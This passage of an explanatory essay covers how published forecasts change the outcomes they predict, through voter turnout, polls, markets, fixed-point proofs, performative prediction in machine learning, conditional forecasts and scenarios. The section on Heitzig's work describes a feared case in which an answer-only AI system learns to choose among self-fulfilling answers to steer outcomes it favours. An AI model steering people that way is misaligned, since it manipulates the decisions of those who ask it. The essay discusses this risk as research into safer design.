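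Westwood and colleagues think the forecasts of 2016 may have had an uneven effect of this kind. The forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70–99% chance of winning, and the websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences. She lost Michigan by 0.2% and Pennsylvania by 0.7%, so an effect on the result is possible. But campaigns also read forecasts and can move money and volunteers in response, which the game did not measure. In their *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, the researchers accept that their work cannot definitively show whether forecasts decided the election.

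Other experiments found the opposite effect. In laboratory elections run by Agranov, Goeree and colleagues, people were more likely to vote when they expected their side to have a larger advantage. Polls raised participation among the expected majority and produced more landslides. So a forecaster can't assume that a confident forecast will keep the leading side's supporters at home.

### Polls and opinions

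Forecasts and polls can also change which side people support. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they were to vote for each of three policies. The researchers then told participants that polls showed public support for each policy at a randomly chosen level between 20% and 80%, and asked again. Raising the stated level from 20% to 80% increased participants' own support by about eight percentage points.

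When the policies were considered separately, only the 13.5-point effect on free trade agreements was statistically significant. The effect was about six points for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and about four for public funding for elections. Free trade divided the political parties less clearly than the other two policies, and more people were undecided about it. People with strong opinions on a policy changed least.

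Rothschild and Malhotra write that polls can produce "opinion cascades", but their figures suggest a modest one. An effect of 8.1 points for a change of 60 is about 0.135 points per point. Suppose support for a policy rises by 20 points for some other reason, everyone sees accurate polls, and each new poll repeats the effect. The total rise is then

20/(1 − 0.135) ≈ 23 points.

Polls would add three points to the original twenty. Even that may be too high, because the experiment measured opinions immediately and could not show whether the change lasted. Toff (2018), in *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion*, found further evidence that reporting public opinion can reinforce it, but only under some conditions.

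In an earlier version of their work, Rothschild and Malhotra also gave some people the probability that a policy would pass instead of a poll result. Those probabilities had no effect on opinions. The published article omits this comparison, so it deserves less weight, but it need not conflict with the turnout game. People learn from a poll what others think, which may be a reason to agree with them. The probability that a policy will pass is more relevant to whether voting is worth the trouble, because it shows whether the result is in doubt.

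### A scenario that moved share prices

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay written as a report from June 2028. In it, AI has replaced many office workers, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The essay carried the label "scenario, not a prediction". On Monday, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. wallstreet-online's *KI zerstört Geschäftsmodelle?* reports that software shares lost more than $200 billion in value.

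The essay was not the only possible cause. On the same day, the AI company Anthropic announced a tool for COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use, and IBM's shares fell 13.2%. Investors were also worried about new US tariffs. Software shares had been falling for months, and Reuters' *Investors rattled as dystopian AI forecasts spark market selloff* (2026) put their loss since the start of the year at 24%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the selloff as perhaps the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

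The particular shares that fell are better evidence of the essay's effect than the size of the total drop. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points. Was a Viral AI Report to Blame?*, notes that American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone all fell after the essay named them. Visa, Mastercard and several delivery companies fell too. Investors had little reason to sell shares in a delivery company because of a COBOL tool, but the essay had described AI agents taking business from such companies. This isn't proof, because Citrini chose companies it thought vulnerable to AI, and other bad news about AI might have hurt the same ones.

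At about 8:15 p.m. on the night of the 2018 US elections, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast mistakenly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives because of faulty inferences from partial counts. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then also rose above 50%. Interest rates on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, and financial experts could find little else to explain it. Some traders may have misread the same partial counts, but the timing makes the forecast a likely cause.

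Neither example shows that a forecast changed the event it described. The Republicans lost the House, and a one-day fall in share prices is very weak evidence about unemployment in 2028. Software shares partly recovered on the Tuesday. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a large trading firm published a rebuttal later that week. The rebuttal may have weakened belief in the scenario. A forecast can therefore cause a reaction without affecting the outcome it predicts, so forecasters should estimate the two effects separately.

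### Hermits and trackers

When an outcome depends on what many people do, its direction depends on how they respond to each other. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, while depositors who join a bank run because they expect others to withdraw are trackers.

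In his model, everyone has a threshold. A hermit with a threshold of 60% takes part in something only if she expects fewer than 60% of people to do so, while a tracker with the same threshold takes part only if he expects more than 60%. A forecast changes what people expect, and so changes whether some of them take part.

Suppose a newspaper forecasts what share of a town's residents, P, will go to the summer fair. Hermits want short queues and trackers want a lively crowd. If everyone believes the forecast and thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a share P of the trackers will go and a share 1 − P of the hermits. Writing t for the proportion of trackers in the town, h for the proportion of hermits, and c for the proportion who will go whatever the newspaper prints, attendance is

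R(P) = tP + h(1 − P) + c.

Each extra percentage point in the forecast changes attendance by t − h points, so a higher forecast raises attendance if there are more trackers than hermits and lowers it if there are fewer. In the table, c is set at 15%, another 15% stay at home whatever happens, and without a forecast everyone would expect half the town to go.

| Mix | No forecast | Forecast of 20% | Forecast of 80% |
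|---|---|---|---|
| 50% hermits, 20% trackers | 50% | 59% | 41% |
| 35% hermits, 35% trackers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% hermits, 50% trackers | 50% | 41% | 59% |

In the first town, a forecast of 80% attendance defeats itself by lowering attendance from 50% to 41%. In the last town, it partly fulfils itself by raising attendance to 59%. In the town with equal numbers, it changes many people's plans but not the total, so a forecaster who sees no change in the total can't conclude that people ignored her forecast.

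The labels depend on the situation, so the same person can be a hermit when choosing a route to drive and a tracker when deciding whether to withdraw savings from a bank. The forecaster can estimate the mix of hermits and trackers by asking whether people gain or lose when others make the same choice. Wheat growers mostly behave as hermits, because each gets a better price when others plant something else.

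Voters are harder to classify. A supporter who stays home because her side looks certain to win behaves like a hermit, while one who turns out because he enjoys backing a winner behaves like a tracker. Different proportions of each could explain why experiments on turnout disagree. Financial markets also contain both. After an alarming forecast, a trader may sell because she expects others to sell, even if she thinks the forecast is wrong, while a long-term investor may buy because their selling has made the shares cheap. The selling may happen much faster than the buying, so a forecaster may measure a different effect after a day than after a month.

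## Finding a forecast that stays true once it is published

If the wheat economist publishes an 80% chance of a glut, the chance falls to 30%, and if the economist publishes 30%, it rises to 75%. The result is below the forecast at 80% and above it at 30%, so the two may match at a forecast between those two figures. If the chance of a glut falls in a straight line as the published figure rises, they match at about 54%. The economist can publish that figure, and the chance of a glut will still be about 54% after growers react.

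A forecast that stays true once it is published is called a fixed point. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani proved that one always exists under two conditions. In the same year, Herbert Simon applied the same mathematics to elections, where voters who hear that a candidate is ahead may switch to her (a bandwagon effect) or to her rival (an underdog effect). Both results counter the view, which Morgenstern had defended in his thesis, that people's reactions must make a public forecast wrong.

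### The 1954 proof

The first condition is that the quantity has a lowest and a highest possible value. The second is that the reaction function, R, is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps.

A square graph shows why these are enough. The published forecast runs along the bottom from 0 to 100%, and the outcome runs up the side on the same scale. The outcome equals the forecast at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. R is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge. At the left edge the forecast is 0%, and the outcome cannot be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 100%, and the outcome cannot be higher, so the curve ends on or below it. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put it, nobody can join the two ends inside the square without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil. The forecast is correct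 wherever the curve touches the diagonal.

The proof needs both conditions. If a price has no upper limit and always ends up £1 above the published forecast, then R(P) = P + 1, which has no jumps but never meets the diagonal. Probabilities and vote shares always have limits, so for them only continuity is in doubt. Grunberg and Modigliani also covered forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the prices of wheat and barley, using a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer whose simplest case is the crossing curve.

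The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find one, whether there is only one, or whether publishing it would do any good. Grunberg and Modigliani nevertheless concluded that the major difficulties of predicting social events "turn out to be those of private predictions" (quoted in Palacio-Vera). On this view, anyone who can forecast wheat prices privately faces no further obstacle to forecasting them publicly. Most of their critics have attacked this conclusion, since nobody disputes the mathematics.

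### Revising a forecast until it settles

Suppose an electricity company publishes the chance, P, of a power cut each evening (the figures are invented). The chance is 60% if nobody hears a forecast, and households use less electricity the higher the published figure is:

R(P) = 0.6 − 0.5P.

If the company publishes its private forecast of 0.6, the chance of a cut falls to 0.3. To find the fixed point, where the published forecast P equals the resulting chance of a cut, it solves P = 0.6 − 0.5P. This gives 1.5P = 0.6, so P = 0.4.

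The company could also reach 0.4 by revising its forecast. It starts with 0.6, works out that this would produce 0.3, tries 0.3, and so on. The first four forecasts are 0.6, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375, and the sequence approaches 0.4. Each forecast misses 0.4 by half as much as the one before, because each extra point in the forecast changes the outcome by only half a point.

Now suppose that households react three times as strongly:

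R(P) = 1.1 − 1.5P,

where any result above 1 counts as 1 and any below 0 counts as 0. The fixed point is 1.1/2.5 = 0.44. But if the company starts at 0.5 and revises as before, it gets 0.35, 0.575, 0.24 and 0.74, and then swings between 0 and 1 for ever. Each revision overshoots by more than the last.

This regress shows only that one way of searching fails, though people once concluded from it that correct public prediction was impossible. The company can instead solve the equation, or move only halfway from each forecast to the outcome it would produce. Starting from 0.5, which would produce 0.35, it tries 0.425. That would produce about 0.46, so it next tries 0.444, which is close to a forecast that would come true.

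In other cases, no forecast stays true once it is published. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe American school districts that predict each pupil's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with a low chance. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that school counsellors often use a fixed cut-off. Suppose a pupil has a 90% chance of graduating with help and a 10% chance without it, and the school helps anyone whose predicted chance is 50% or less. R is then 90% for every forecast up to 50% and 10% for every forecast above it, so it never equals the forecast.

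No single forecast is correct here. If the forecaster says 90%, the pupil gets no help and has a 10% chance. If she says 10%, the pupil gets help and has a 90% chance. Even her best choice, 50%, misses by 40 percentage points, because the pupil's chance is either 10% or 90%. She could instead give the school two conditional forecasts, one of the pupil's chance with help and one of the chance without it.

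### Votes, rounded figures and prices

Critics of the 1954 proof have argued that such jumps are common. Harel collects three of their examples.

Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that votes come in whole numbers. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can be 50% or 60% but nothing in between. If six people vote for her when the forecast is 50% or less, and five when it is higher, no forecast of her share will be right. Øfsti and Østerberg added in the same year that forecasters round their figures, and that readers would treat 42.8752% as 43% even if they saw every digit. Richard Henshel argued in 1995 that prices have jumps too. Shops charge $39.99 because they think many customers will refuse to pay $40, and if they are right, demand drops suddenly at $40.

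Harel concludes that the theorem does not apply in many cases, and that forecasters must check each case. This is logically correct, but the size of a jump in R matters more than whether there is one. If no jump is larger than one percentage point, some forecast must still come within a point of the outcome, because a jump that small cannot carry the curve far past the diagonal. One vote in an electorate of ten million is 0.00001 of a percentage point. Rounding matters a little more when people react strongly. With R(P) = 1.1 − 1.5P, publishing a figure half a point too high lowers the outcome by three-quarters of a point, so the forecast misses by 1.25 points, which few people would call a failure.

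Simon was still writing about the problem more than forty years after his proof, in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). His result concerns vote shares, and a forecast that only names the winner is harder to keep true once it is published. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home when they hear she will win, so she loses, and turn out in force when they hear she will lose, so she wins. Neither announcement can come true, although a forecast of her exact share might.

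A forecaster can therefore ignore most small steps and look for large ones. Large steps often come from a single decision that depends on a threshold, such as a counsellor's cut-off or a rule that releases emergency funds when a risk passes 20%.

### Knowing how people will react

A fixed point is useful to a forecaster only if they can find it. Grunberg and Modigliani, whom Harel quotes on this, argued that anyone who can make a correct private forecast must already know how people form expectations and act on them, and can use that knowledge to work out how people will react to a public forecast.

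That is too quick. An economist may have learned from thirty harvests how much wheat growers plant when nobody publishes a forecast, and have no idea what they would do if somebody did. Palacio-Vera adds that the forecaster must know how far people will believe her, because each degree of belief has a different fixed point. Suppose only half the households believe the electricity company, and the rest behave as if they had heard nothing. Then

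R(P) = 0.6 − 0.25P,

and the fixed point is 0.48 instead of 0.4. If the company assumes that everyone believes it and publishes 0.4, the chance of a cut will be 0.5. A run of such misses might lower belief further, which would move the fixed point again.

Palacio-Vera describes how the economist Kurt Rothschild extended the 1954 work in 1964. The extension concerns a farm product whose price rises and falls in cycles. If the published forecasts are perfect, the swings shrink and the price settles, but even small errors in the forecasts keep it from ever settling.

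The prospects are better in Palacio-Vera's own model, because people in it learn from their mistakes. If enough of them are hermits, who avoid the crowd, the group settles at a level that does not depend on how far they believed the forecaster. She can publish that level without knowing how credible she is, as long as she could have predicted it privately. If everyone is a tracker, who follows the crowd, and fully believes her, her public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was available, because people act on the expectations it creates. But this learning takes several rounds, and someone forecasting a radical change may get only one.

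Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a market in which traders are uncertain about the future and showed that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This can happen even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, and it has nothing to do with whole votes or rounded prices. The result is a serious problem for Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion, because forecasters usually want to use all the data they have.

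### Inventors and opponents

Harel sorts reactions by asking whether the forecaster can predict them and whether people are trying to prove her wrong.

He calls a reaction weak if the forecaster can predict it and people have some other aim. Growers who switch crops to earn more money react weakly, no matter how much wheat they stop planting. Whether a correct public forecast exists in such cases depends on the shape of R.

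A strong reaction is one that the forecaster cannot predict, although nobody is trying to falsify her forecast. Harel's example is a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days unless someone deflects it, which no existing technology can do. An engineer reads the forecast and invents a way to deflect the asteroid, so it misses. The physicist could not have predicted this reaction because it depended on an idea nobody had yet had. Harel concludes that a correct public forecast is impossible in such cases because nobody can write down R.

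Harel accepts that inventions can also make private forecasts wrong, but points out that a warning can prompt an otherwise very unlikely invention. But his conclusion is too strong for forecasts that state a probability. The physicist cannot describe the invention in advance, but she may be able to judge how likely engineers are to find some way of deflecting the asteroid. If she puts that at 20%, and expects them to try just as hard after a slightly less alarming forecast, she can publish an 80% chance of impact. Her estimate may be poor, and if she has no basis for one, Harel's conclusion holds.

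Finally, a reaction is vicious if people aim to make the forecast false. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this case to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first. Harel describes it as a game with two moves. A scientist publishes a number, then an opponent who controls the outcome sees it and chooses any other number, so the scientist always loses.

Grunberg and Modigliani thought this hardly ever happened. Harel disagrees, and imagines a government that controls the price of wheat and forecasts how much farmers will grow at that price. The farmers want a higher price, so they deliberately grow less than the forecast. They lose money that year, but the shortage makes the controlled price look too low, and the government may raise it. Harel suggests that some real shortages under price controls may have this cause, but accepts that there are other explanations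 and that firms would hide such a plan. The story is more believable for three large companies than for thousands of farmers, each of whom would do better by letting the others grow less.

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that a forecaster could not escape such an opponent even by keeping the forecast secret. He imagined someone who wants to avoid being predicted and has the same data, laws and ability to calculate as the predictor. This person can repeat the predictor's calculation, learn what the secret prediction must be, and do something else. According to Scriven, this would be true even if nothing in physics happened by chance and the predictor's knowledge had no limits.

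A year later, the philosophers David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven had assumed both people could finish their calculations. The predictor and the other person each have to work through what the other will calculate. Suppose each needs at least one more step than the other takes. The predictor can finish if he has time for 1,001 steps and the other person has time for 1,000, and the other person can finish if the numbers are reversed. But no pair of numbers lets both of them finish.

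If Lewis and Richardson are right, people are not unpredictable in principle, and the result depends on who can calculate for longer.

### Stable predictions in machine learning

A program that makes thousands of predictions can learn from data how people react to them. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a program, or "model", to predict which customers will fail to repay a loan. If the bank charges risky customers more interest, more of them fail to repay. Customers may also change how they handle their money to look safer. The old data no longer describe them, so the bank retrains the model on new data, and then customers react to the new model.

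Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues set out a general theory of this problem in 2020, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in their survey. A model is "stable" if, after the bank uses it and collects the resulting data, no other available model would fit those data better. The bank then has no reason to retrain. A stable model is like a fixed point, except that its predictions need not be perfect.

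Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount. The loss is the measure of error that the bank tries to minimise; γ is how sharply it curves upwards around the best model, and β is how strongly its slope responds to a change in the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single number scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast changes the outcome by less than one point. The electricity company's revisions therefore settled when households changed the outcome by half a point, and swung wildly when they changed it by one and a half.

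A stable model may not be the "optimal" one, meaning the model with the smallest error once people have reacted to it. The bank can check from its own data that a model is stable, but to check that it is optimal, the bank would need to know how customers would have reacted to every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also note that a model can reduce its error either by fitting people's behaviour better or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, a video service that shows everyone the same three clips will predict very accurately what they watch.

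The 2020 result requires people's reactions to change smoothly, so it does not cover the school with a cut-off. Perdomo showed in 2025 that a program can make well-calibrated predictions without that assumption by choosing them partly at random. Suppose it handles many pupils like the one described earlier, and publishes 50% for a random half of them and 51% for the rest. Only the pupils given 50% get help, and 90% of them graduate, compared with 10% of the others. Overall, half the pupils graduate, close to the average prediction of 50.5%. The predictions are therefore well calibrated when 50% and 51% are counted together, even though each figure is badly wrong on its own.

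The program can do this without being given R. In one of Perdomo's procedures, it keeps a record of its past errors. To assess a possible new prediction, it adds up its errors at similar figures, giving the closest ones the most weight. A positive total means outcomes were mostly higher than predicted, and a negative total means they were mostly lower. The program then looks for a figure at which the total is zero. If the total is positive at 0% and negative at 100%, such a figure must exist, by the same crossing argument that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used. But here the program builds the curve from its own record, so the curve has no jumps even when R does.

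The procedure works even against an opponent who sees each prediction before deciding what to do. Harel's vicious opponent can make every exact forecast false, but over a long series he cannot stop outcomes from matching forecasts on average. The forecasts may still be nearly useless, since an opponent who always does whatever was forecast as less likely can keep the program's forecasts near 50%.

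The program also needs a lot of data. Its average error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many cases. That is feasible for a bank or a school district, but a forecaster of radical change has far fewer similar cases.

Perdomo also warns that a calibrated forecast may be a bad one to publish. In the school, such a forecast leaves half the pupils without help. If the program predicted 50% for every pupil, all of them would get help and 90% would graduate, although its predictions would look much worse.

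In Perdomo's own example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. The calibrated program's forecasts stay close to 50%, with an average Brier score of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. If the program always forecast 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the score would be 0.01. If it always forecast 100%, the event would happen 99% of the time and the score would be the same. The two forecasts are equally accurate, but if the event is a patient's recovery, far more patients would recover if the program published 100%.

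### When several forecasts would come true

Merton's bank has more than one correct forecast, because depositors bring about whichever outcome they expect, failure or survival. This can happen whenever a higher forecast makes the event more likely, because a rising curve can cross the diagonal several times. A curve that never rises, like the electricity company's, can cross it only once. If there are several crossings, a forecaster who publishes the figure at one of them helps to choose the outcome, and she will look right whichever figure she picks.

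In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) considers what an AI system should do in this position. Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building systems that answer questions but never act. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks such a system how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and a confident answer will bring in more money and effort. Three answers would each come true: 10%, 80% and 90%. The 80% answer is unstable, because repeated revision would move a slightly lower starting answer down to 10% and a slightly higher one up to 90%.

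If the system picks one of these figures, it makes a decision about the founder's company for reasons she never gave it. Heitzig fears that a capable system could learn to use this freedom to bring about outcomes it favours, such as ones that are easy to predict.

The system could instead report the chance of success if nobody heard an answer, which is 40% in the example. Heitzig objects that the founder will hear the answer, so this figure doesn't apply to her. If the system announced 40%, the chance would fall to about 31%.

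Heitzig proposes that the system use a fixed rule to find an interval and report that. The system starts from the 40% and calculates that announcing it would lead to a 31% chance. Announcing 31% would lead to about 23%, then 17%, and so on down towards 10%. The system therefore reports "between 10% and 40%". If the investors settle on any single figure in that range, the resulting chance will also be in the range. Announcing 10% produces 10%, announcing 40% produces 31%, and the figures in between produce results in between. If the starting point had been 85%, the same rule would have given an interval from 85% to 90%. The rule leaves the system no choice about what to report, though the report still influences the investors. Heitzig does not mind that, because people ask for forecasts in order to act on them.

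Besides continuity, the rule assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of the event, so it does not cover power cuts or wheat gluts. It also assumes that the reaction to a range always falls within the span of reactions to the single figures in it. Investors who dislike uncertainty might break this assumption, since "between 10% and 40%" could put them off more than a plain 10% would. Heitzig's argument is mathematical, and he does not test how people respond to such ranges.

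The interval also leaves out 80% and 90%, although either would have come true. Heitzig's defence is that someone who started at 40% and kept revising would never reach them. He also describes a wider answer that includes the starting point and every figure that would come true, which here runs from 10% to 90%. This treats all the possible outcomes alike but tells the investors very little. Whoever designs the system has to choose between the two rules before the founder asks her question. That choice can also determine what happens to her company, because investors who hear "between 10% and 40%" may abandon a business that a forecast of 90% would have saved.

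## Conditional forecasts, scenarios and withheld forecasts

If no single figure would stay true after publication, or if publishing the one that would stay true would do harm, a forecaster can publish conditional forecasts or scenarios instead, or publish nothing.

### An epidemic with no correct forecast

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use an epidemic to show how two forecasts can be correct together when no single forecast is. In their simplified example, officials order social distancing if the published chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens.

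No published figure can be correct, as with the school's cut-off for extra help, because publishing any figure above 50% makes the actual chance 0%, and publishing any other figure makes it 100%.

The forecaster can instead publish a conditional forecast that the chance of an outbreak is 0% with distancing and 100% without it. Officials compare the figures and order distancing. The outbreak doesn't come, and both parts of the forecast are true.

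This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditional on. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecast also affects the outcome in other ways, knowing only which things can influence which others is not enough to be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists. One may still exist, just as a single forecast sometimes has a fixed point.

If residents read "100% without distancing" and voluntarily stay at home, the condition fails, and the outbreak may not come even if officials do nothing. The forecaster can add the residents' behaviour to her conditions, but then she has to make four forecasts instead of two. With ten yes-or-no conditions she would need 1,024, and most readers would not know which one applied to them.

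It can also fail if officials know something the forecaster does not. Suppose they order distancing when either her forecast or a confidential hospital report alarms them. If her forecast was reassuring and they acted anyway, the hospital report must have been bad, so an outbreak is more likely even with distancing. If her forecast was alarming, we can't infer anything about the hospital report from their decision. The chance of an outbreak with distancing therefore depends on what she published, which is the problem she was trying to avoid.

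### Scoring the action nobody took

Once officials have ordered distancing, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the forecaster's score would be the same if she had given her prediction for that case a 60% chance instead of 100%.

She may even gain by lying. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, which works like this if we imagine a company choosing between two advertising campaigns. Campaign A has a 50% chance of success and campaign B has a 25% chance. The company will run whichever one the forecaster rates higher. If she is honest, it runs A, and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she says that A has only a 20% chance, it runs B, and her expected score is

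(0.25 × 0.75²) + (0.75 × 0.25²) ≈ 0.19.

The lie therefore improves her score. It also halves the company's chance of success, and nobody finds out because the company never runs A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules such as the Brier score cannot guarantee honesty here unless we know more about how people will choose.

They propose two remedies. One is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. If the company pays her £1 when the campaign succeeds, she expects 50p for honesty and 25p for the lie. She would also expect 50p if she said that A had a 90% chance, since the company would still run A. To discourage such exaggeration, the company can add a small bonus for accuracy. With a bonus of 20p × (1 − Brier score), she expects about 65p if she is honest, 62p if she exaggerates and 41p if she gets the company to run B. The bonus must be small enough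 that she never gains by steering the company to the worse campaign, so the company needs some idea of how much the two campaigns' chances of success differ.

The other remedy is to stop rewarding forecasters for easy questions. The expected Brier score combines the squared gap between the stated and true chances with a measure of how hard the outcome is to predict. The lie improved her score by making the outcome easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues would score only an estimate of the squared gap. If people take the same action in n cases, she forecasts f for each, and the event happens in a share s of them, the estimate is

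(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

Suppose ten towns order distancing, a forecaster gives each a 10% chance of an outbreak, and four have one. Her score is 0.3² − 0.24/9 ≈ 0.06, where 0.3 is the gap between her 10% forecast and the 40% outbreak rate. The subtraction allows for the gap that luck alone would produce. The formula needs at least two cases for each action taken, and someone forecasting a single national epidemic has only one.

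Under this second method, the forecaster no longer gains by lying about campaign A, but loses nothing by it either. To catch the lie, the company would sometimes have to run the campaign that looks worse. If it did so one time in ten, it could multiply the Brier scores from those cases by ten, and the forecaster would do best by being honest about both campaigns. A company might agree to this, but a government could hardly decide at random whether to order distancing.

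### Central banks and their own decisions

Central banks forecast inflation and also set the interest rate that influences it, so they have to choose what to assume about their own future decisions. The Bank of England takes its assumption from financial markets. Its July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contains a central projection and two scenarios, all based on the interest rates that market prices implied over the 15 working days to 20 July.

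Readers can learn something about policy from such a forecast. Suppose it shows inflation at 1.5% in two years, below the Bank's 2% target. The assumed interest rates are then probably too high, and the Bank may set lower ones. Once investors realise this, market rates fall and no longer follow the assumed path. Nobody can then check whether the Bank was right about how the assumed rates would have affected inflation.

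Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, publishes a forecast of its own interest rate. In December 2025, with the rate at 4%, the forecast was consistent with one or two cuts during 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Norway Central Bank Keeps Rate On Hold* (2026). By March, after war in the Middle East pushed up inflation, the bank expected to raise the rate to between 4.25% and 4.5% by the end of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *Norway Central Bank Holds Key Rate; Signals Rate Hike* (2026). The bank raised the rate to 4.5% in September, according to dpa-AFX's *Norges Bank Signals Rate Hike Ahead To Rein In Inflation* (2026).

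A household that took out a loan expecting cuts would have paid more interest than it planned. The Norwegian committee said in March that the path of interest rates would depend on economic developments, but that condition is too vague to test. It would be more useful to say how far the rate would rise if, for example, oil became a third more expensive.

Neither approach removes the effect of publication entirely. In May 2026, investingLive (2026) reported that Catherine Mann, a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, was worried that high inflation late in the year would be built into wage deals for 2027. If unions ask for bigger pay rises because they read a forecast of high inflation, the forecast affects inflation even if interest rates don't change, so making it conditional on interest rates doesn't help.

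In February the Bank of England published a central projection, but in April, with energy prices very uncertain, it set out three scenarios, which investingLive describes as mild, moderate and severe. Policymakers then used them to explain what they might do. Swati Dhingra thought the Bank could probably avoid raising rates in the moderate case. Sarah Breeden said it would have to act quickly, and perhaps forcefully, if the war lasted and inflation began to feed on itself. Whereas the epidemic forecaster predicted the outcome of each action, Dhingra and Breeden told people how the Bank would respond to different outcomes, without saying which to expect.

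### Several futures, none of them promised

Herman Kahn, whose list of a hundred innovations proved overconfident, did much to popularise scenarios. He and Wiener used them to draw attention to causes and to the moments when people could choose differently. In *The Year 2000*, they described a "surprise-free" world, in which existing trends mostly continued, and several variations on it.

In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985) recounts how the oil company Shell adapted Kahn's approach. He directed this work from 1971 to 1981, after an early trial at Shell's French company. Planners there had considered two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether the government would open up the oil market. They combined these into four scenarios, but managers learned little from them.

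Wack's team then began to separate what was uncertain from what earlier events had already settled. His example is heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict that places downstream will flood several days later. The team looked for causes already at work in the oil market. For example, Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but could not usefully spend the income from pumping much more oil, so it had good reason to leave some in the ground.

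In 1972, the team presented two groups of scenarios. In the first, the oil supply was disrupted and governments and companies responded in different ways. In the second, there was enough oil. The planners wanted this second group to show managers how much would have to go right for that to happen. One scenario in it, called "three-miracles", required oil companies to find large reserves in every major region at once. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each region. If there were three regions and their chances were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3³ ≈ 3%.

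Wack's account suggests that Shell's scenarios were partly predictions, although an article in Harvard Business Review (2013) maintains that they were never really about predicting the future. By 1973, his team was sure that oil prices would rise sharply, and left open only when, by how much and how people would respond. The 1972 scenarios had put the disruption in 1975, and it came in the autumn of 1973, so their fame depends partly on a correct forecast of the event, though not of its date. Wack was also describing his own team's success, though he admits that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios.

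The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, uses scenarios to avoid forecasting how much greenhouse gas people will emit. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes 40 scenarios that the panel produced with six computer models. The panel sorted them into four families by whether the world became more integrated or more regional, and whether people cared more about economic growth or the environment. The warming estimates for each emissions path are conditional forecasts. Lempert and colleagues point out that the panel worked by consensus and left out deeply unpleasant futures, so the 40 scenarios did not cover everything that might happen.

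Critics object that readers treat a vivid story as a prediction whatever its author calls it, and there is some evidence for this. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to the Soviet Union invading Poland and the United States breaking off relations with the Soviet Union than another group gave to the break in relations alone. This is an error, because the first event includes the second. Each extra detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from those before it, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%. The Citrini essay of February 2026 also carried a label saying it was not a prediction, but investors still seem to have sold shares in companies it named.

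Lempert and colleagues add that people prefer stories that centre on one dramatic event, which may lead scenario writers to neglect problems that build up slowly. An author can reduce the danger by publishing several scenarios with different endings and giving a separate probability for the main claim. Readers may still remember only the most frightening scenario, or assume that the middle one is the forecast.

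### Plans that need less prediction

Even with a good set of scenarios, planners still have to decide what to do. Lempert and colleagues complain that scenario planners choose their few futures somewhat arbitrarily and have no systematic way to compare policies across them. In their alternative, robust decision making, a computer generates hundreds or even millions of possible futures, and analysts look for a plan that does tolerably well in nearly all of them.

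They measure this by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have. Shell's planners had used a similar idea when they asked how much the company would regret preparing for an oil crisis that came five or fifteen years late.

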